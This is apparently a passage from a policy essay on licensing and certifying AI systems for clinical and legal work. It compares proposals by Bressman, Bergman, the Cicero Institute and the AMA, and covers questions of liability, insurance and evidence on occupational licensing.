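Bressman and colleagues developed a similar idea in November 2025. Existing rules for medical software suit a product that one manufacturer builds for one narrow task. A newer product may combine one company's model, another's further training and a third's add-ons, which makes it unclear who is accountable. As Penn LDI summarises the proposal, an AI system would pass "national board examinations" in defined skills, then complete a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited health system. Ideally, a new federal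 board would license it for particular functions and patients, with a stated degree of autonomy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would still assess products before they reach the market, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. Each hospital would then decide which licensed functions the system may perform there.

The accredited centres would have experienced staff and good records, which would help with testing. But a system that does well in a large teaching hospital may do worse in a clinic whose medication lists are out of date. Each new clinic should therefore start with silent running, even if the system already has a licence.

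Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a more specific version in April 2026. An AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the USMLE, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its work. Its licence would last one or two years. Bergman's example in the Penn LDI interview is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. A licensed system there might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but could not prescribe without a clinician.

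Requiring a median score would exclude few leading models. Half of human candidates score below the median on any one exam, but these models already answer nearly all USMLE questions correctly. The requirement would also test a system on surgery and childbirth even if it only renews prescriptions. And since 2022 the first part of the USMLE has reported only a pass or fail, so a regulator would need scores that the exam's organisers do not give to candidates.

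The number of supervised patients matters much more, and Bergman does not specify it in the interview. A few hundred would be far fewer than the 3,000 clean cases that the clinic's limit on serious errors requires.

Bergman argues that AI that only helps clinicians cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients can be seen. Only systems that work with little or no supervision would expand capacity. This is a strong argument for eventually letting AI act alone, but it also means the licence in the rural example would relieve only part of the shortage, since every prescription would still need a clinician.

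Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. Its certificates would bind the states, but states could still set rules on supervision and the scope of practice. A single national test makes sense because a model's medical knowledge is the same in every state, and 50 separate exams would mostly duplicate one another. The main drawback is that a mistake in the national standard would affect every state at once. State pilots also produce evidence sooner, as Utah's have. Bressman warns, though, that states should set clear standards and not leave the terms to developers.

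### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale set up, wants states to act without waiting for Congress. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed to deliver clinical services through AI. The text cited here is version 2.0, from August. Nonalgorithmic's account of version 2.1, which followed in September, describes the same main provisions.

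A new company would normally start with a two-year provisional licence in a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies operate under special rules while the state collects data. It could apply for a full licence earlier if it had clearly met benchmarks set by the director of the state's licensing division. These benchmarks must require the AI to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty.

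The phrase "reasonably prudent" resembles the test in negligence law, where a court asks what a careful provider would have done for one patient. A certifier needs an error rate, and the phrase does not specify whose error rate to use. The median pharmacist and a minimally competent one might both count as reasonably prudent, but choosing one instead of the other reversed the conclusion about the clinic's AI system.

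The director could also cap the number of patients or require physicians to review a set number of cases. These powers are optional, so one state might require 3,000 reviewed cases and its neighbour none. No cap would apply to patients with a physician's referral or attestation who have several chronic conditions or cannot see a suitable clinician in reasonable time. Many people who need repeat prescriptions would qualify for this exemption, so the cap would do little to limit the harm from an early fault. The director could still require physicians to review these patients' cases.

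The state would have 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the research plan needs a full ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence once a company official swore that it met the minimum insurance, safety and reporting requirements. This licence would last 90 days or until the state decided, whichever came first.

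During those 90 days, the state would rely on the developer's word. The invented clinic handles about 10,000 renewals in that time. An unfit system would make about 49 serious errors, compared with about 5 from a fit system and 20 from the clinic's own doctors. The deadline has a reasonable purpose, since a slow agency could otherwise block a useful system without giving a reason. A safer penalty for delay would be to refund the company's fee and let it begin silent running.

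The bill also makes new restrictions hard to adopt. Any general rule or benchmark that materially narrows what licensed companies may do, or creates a new barrier to entry, would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board. The governor would appoint the members and could dismiss them at any time. The director would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients. A state that wanted every company to complete more supervised cases might therefore have to prove a danger that only those cases would reveal. The state could still impose conditions on a particular company during the provisional period.

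The bill's record-keeping rule is also weak. Companies would have to keep a copy of every version of their system for two years so that inspectors could replay its decisions, but the bill exempts parts that the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. In many products, that is the part most likely to have caused the error. A certifier could close this gap by refusing to certify any system whose model supplier will not keep the certified version available.

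The Cicero Institute argues that patients already use health apps that nobody supervises, and that an AI that acts like a doctor should be "licensed, insured, and regulated like a doctor". Requiring insurance is an improvement on uninsured apps. The comparison with doctors is less convincing, because the bill lets each state's director decide whether an AI system has to pass exams or work under supervision first.

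Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Such drafts become official policy only after a task force votes on them and legislators on ALEC's board approve them.

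### The American Medical Association's position

The AMA published its own framework in October 2026. Its central principle, which Nonalgorithmic quotes, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes four questions the AMA will use to apply this principle, covering which tasks an AI system may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable.

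The AMA would authorise a system to perform a defined function, but its policy is that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. Some doctors want to go further, and a resolution submitted for the AMA's June meeting called for model legislation to stop the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Delegates at that meeting did adopt a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The October framework seems more open to autonomy, since it sets conditions under which AI might take over clinical functions.

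The AMA represents people whose work these systems could replace, which is a reason to examine its objections but not to dismiss them. Its principle fits the evidence on exams and probation well, because it ties permission to performance on the job. To apply it, a certifier would still have to decide how many cases a system must handle and how many errors it may make. Without those figures, doctors could reject every system for lack of evidence, and developers could call almost any pilot sufficient.

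### Licensing a company, a system or a function

Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, objects to the Cicero bill because software would make the decision instead of a doctor, whom a state can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. Under the bill, the state could fine the company or revoke its licence, but the company's medical director, a physician who oversees safety, would not be automatically liable for the software's decision.

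Licensing a company at least provides someone to sue and insure, but the company might replace the tested model with another. Licensing a particular system avoids this because the permission covers only what the certifier tested, but software has no money to compensate a patient. Licensing a function prevents a system that is good at renewing prescriptions for blood pressure tablets from diagnosing chest pain, though it doesn't settle who will pay for mistakes.

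A single licence can cover all of these. A company could hold it for a named version of a system that performs a named function. The Cicero bill does part of this by limiting a company to uses that match its model's validated specifications. The remaining dispute is mainly over how much blame each party should bear.

Suppose the clinic's AI system renews a blood thinner even though the patient's blood test is overdue, and the patient has a serious bleed. If the system had the test date and ignored it, the developer seems most at fault. If the clinic never connected the system to its laboratory records, the clinic seems most at fault. If a doctor approved the renewal, who is most at fault depends on whether the doctor had time to check.

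The AMA's liability brief, which Nonalgorithmic describes, follows this reasoning. It assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Doctors would answer only for judgement they can "meaningfully exercise", which should protect a doctor whose employer expects them to approve a hundred renewals an hour. Bressman and colleagues use a rule that is easier to apply, in which the supervising clinician and institution are liable under restricted licences and for riskier functions, and developers become liable as autonomy increases. But this rule could leave a doctor responsible for rare errors that reviewers are known to miss, and give the developer less reason to prevent them.

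Under the Cicero bill, the licensed company would owe the patient a professional duty of care. While the company was in the sandbox, a state cap would limit damages for pain and other non-economic harm, unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. Patients could still recover all their medical costs and lost earnings. Because the cap would apply when the least was known about the system's safety, early patients harmed by its undiscovered faults could receive less compensation than later ones.

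Insurance must also account for the possibility that one fault affects every copy of a system. The bill requires cover that reflects the number of patients, and gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example. Suppose 50 clinics like the invented one use the same unfit system, and it makes 10,000 serious errors a year across all of them. If one error in 100 leads to a $1 million claim, the claims come to $100 million, of which the example policy would pay 3%.

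### What evidence each scheme demands

| Proposal | Evidence before full permission | Who decides | What it permits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | AI board exams and a supervised pilot | Ideally a federal board | Named functions, patients and degree of autonomy | Benchmarks rerun every year |
| Bergman and colleagues | Median USMLE scores and a set number of supervised patients | A federal office | A defined scope in one setting | One or two years |
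| Cicero Institute, normal route | Benchmarks based on a prudent provider, with supervised cases optional | A state licensing director | Clinical services within the model's validated uses | Provisional for two years, then a full licence with annual reports |
| Cicero Institute, missed deadline | The company's sworn statement | Nobody, until the state acts | Provisional practice | Up to 90 days |

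None of these schemes relies on exams alone. Bressman's and Bergman's both require supervised cases, which makes them stronger than the Cicero bill, where a director can waive this requirement. Bergman's is the most specific about exams, which now distinguish leading systems less than the other evidence does. Bressman's and Bergman's schemes would both be more convincing with a minimum number of cases, a separate limit on serious errors and a check on how many errors the reviewers miss.

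Relying on a developer's own results is risky even if the developer is honest. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the program at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and performed considerably worse than its developer had reported. The Cicero bill's annual reports come from the licensed company, so a state should have independent reviewers check a sample of the cases behind them.

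Different bodies could issue the certificate and the licence. An independent national certifier could test each version of a system and publish its error rates. Each state could then decide whether that evidence justified a licence, and each clinic could decide whether the system worked with its own records. The Cicero bill already lets a state accept outside certification as proof that a company meets its benchmarks. Dividing the decisions this way would also give developers less to gain from pressuring the certifier, since a developer that won an easy certificate would still have to satisfy a state and a clinic.

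### Rules on legal work

Laws have mostly regulated the people and firms behind an AI system, and set few requirements for the system's accuracy. American states forbid unlicensed people to practise law, which usually includes advising someone on their particular case. A website can sell a blank claim form, but software that advises a creditor which claim to bring may break this rule.

Some states have made exceptions for software. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that selling the program Quicken Family Lawyer amounted to practising law without a licence. The state legislature responded the same year by exempting software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. North Carolina's exemption, from 2016, requires a lawyer to have reviewed each blank template, among other conditions. These rules suit fixed forms better than a language model that writes a different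 document for every client, because such a notice is no evidence of accuracy and a lawyer cannot review in advance every claim that a model might draft.

England restricts a shorter list of activities. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation, but anyone may give general legal advice. An AI system can therefore advise a business on an unpaid invoice without authorisation, but a company that conducts the court case needs authorisation, which Garfield AI has. The authorisation resembles a company licence, except that named solicitors remain responsible for the work.

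Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for new kinds of legal service in 2020, and Arizona began licensing law firms with non-lawyer owners in 2021. Both changes make it easier for technology companies to invest in legal services. Utah's sandbox also collects complaints of harm, but these measure quality as crudely as lawyers' disciplinary records do.

Consumer protection law comes closer to requiring a test. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never checking whether its output matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. But this kind of enforcement begins only after a product reaches the public.

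In 2026 an AI system can reach legal clients through a responsible lawyer, an authorised firm, a sandbox or an exemption for self-help software. For debt claims, the largest gap in these arrangements is protection for the person being sued. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) found that more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits in the American jurisdictions with data ended in default judgments, usually because the defendant did not respond. If an AI system names the wrong debtor, the court may never hear about the mistake, and the client has little reason to complain. A certifier should therefore check filed claims against the underlying documents and count errors that harm the debtor as serious.

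### Whether licensing raises quality or restricts supply

Research on human occupations gives both sides of the AI dispute some support. A White House review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that stricter licensing often raised prices but was associated with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found that stricter licensing in an online market for home repairs was associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers. Satisfaction is an incomplete measure, though, since few customers can tell whether an electrician has left a dangerous fault inside a wall.

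The study most relevant to doctors' opposition to AI prescribing is about nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can do some of a doctor's work. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared states that let nurse practitioners work more independently with states that required more involvement by doctors. The stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16% and had no detectable effect on infant mortality. Doctors' organisations can therefore be wrong when they say that patients need a doctor's supervision. But nurse practitioners had already trained and passed exams, and routine check-ups rarely involve a life-threatening decision, so the study does not show that an untested AI system would be equally safe.

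Licensing seems to help more when the quality of practitioners varies widely and clients cannot judge it. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when some states and cities introduced licences and others did not. Requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. New AI systems may have more in common with those midwives than with today's nurse practitioners, because patients cannot easily tell a good system from a bad one. This supports a basic safety test much more clearly than a rule that a doctor must approve every decision forever.

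The same research is a reason to be suspicious of AI companies' proposals where they protect the companies. The Cicero bill is meant to stop doctors from using regulation to limit competition, but its cap on damages reduces what companies pay for mistakes, and its six-vote rule makes it harder to strengthen the standards later. Expensive tests would also favour established developers, so a certifier could charge small developers less while requiring the same number of supervised cases.

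Strict testing reduces patients' access to care less when it applies to software than when it applies to doctors. When a medical exam excludes a fifth of new doctors, patients lose the appointments those doctors would have offered. But a certifier can reject four of five AI systems and the remaining one can still handle every renewal, provided it has enough computing power. Strict testing of software instead leads to higher prices, because the remaining company has no competitors, and to greater harm if the only certified system has an undetected fault.
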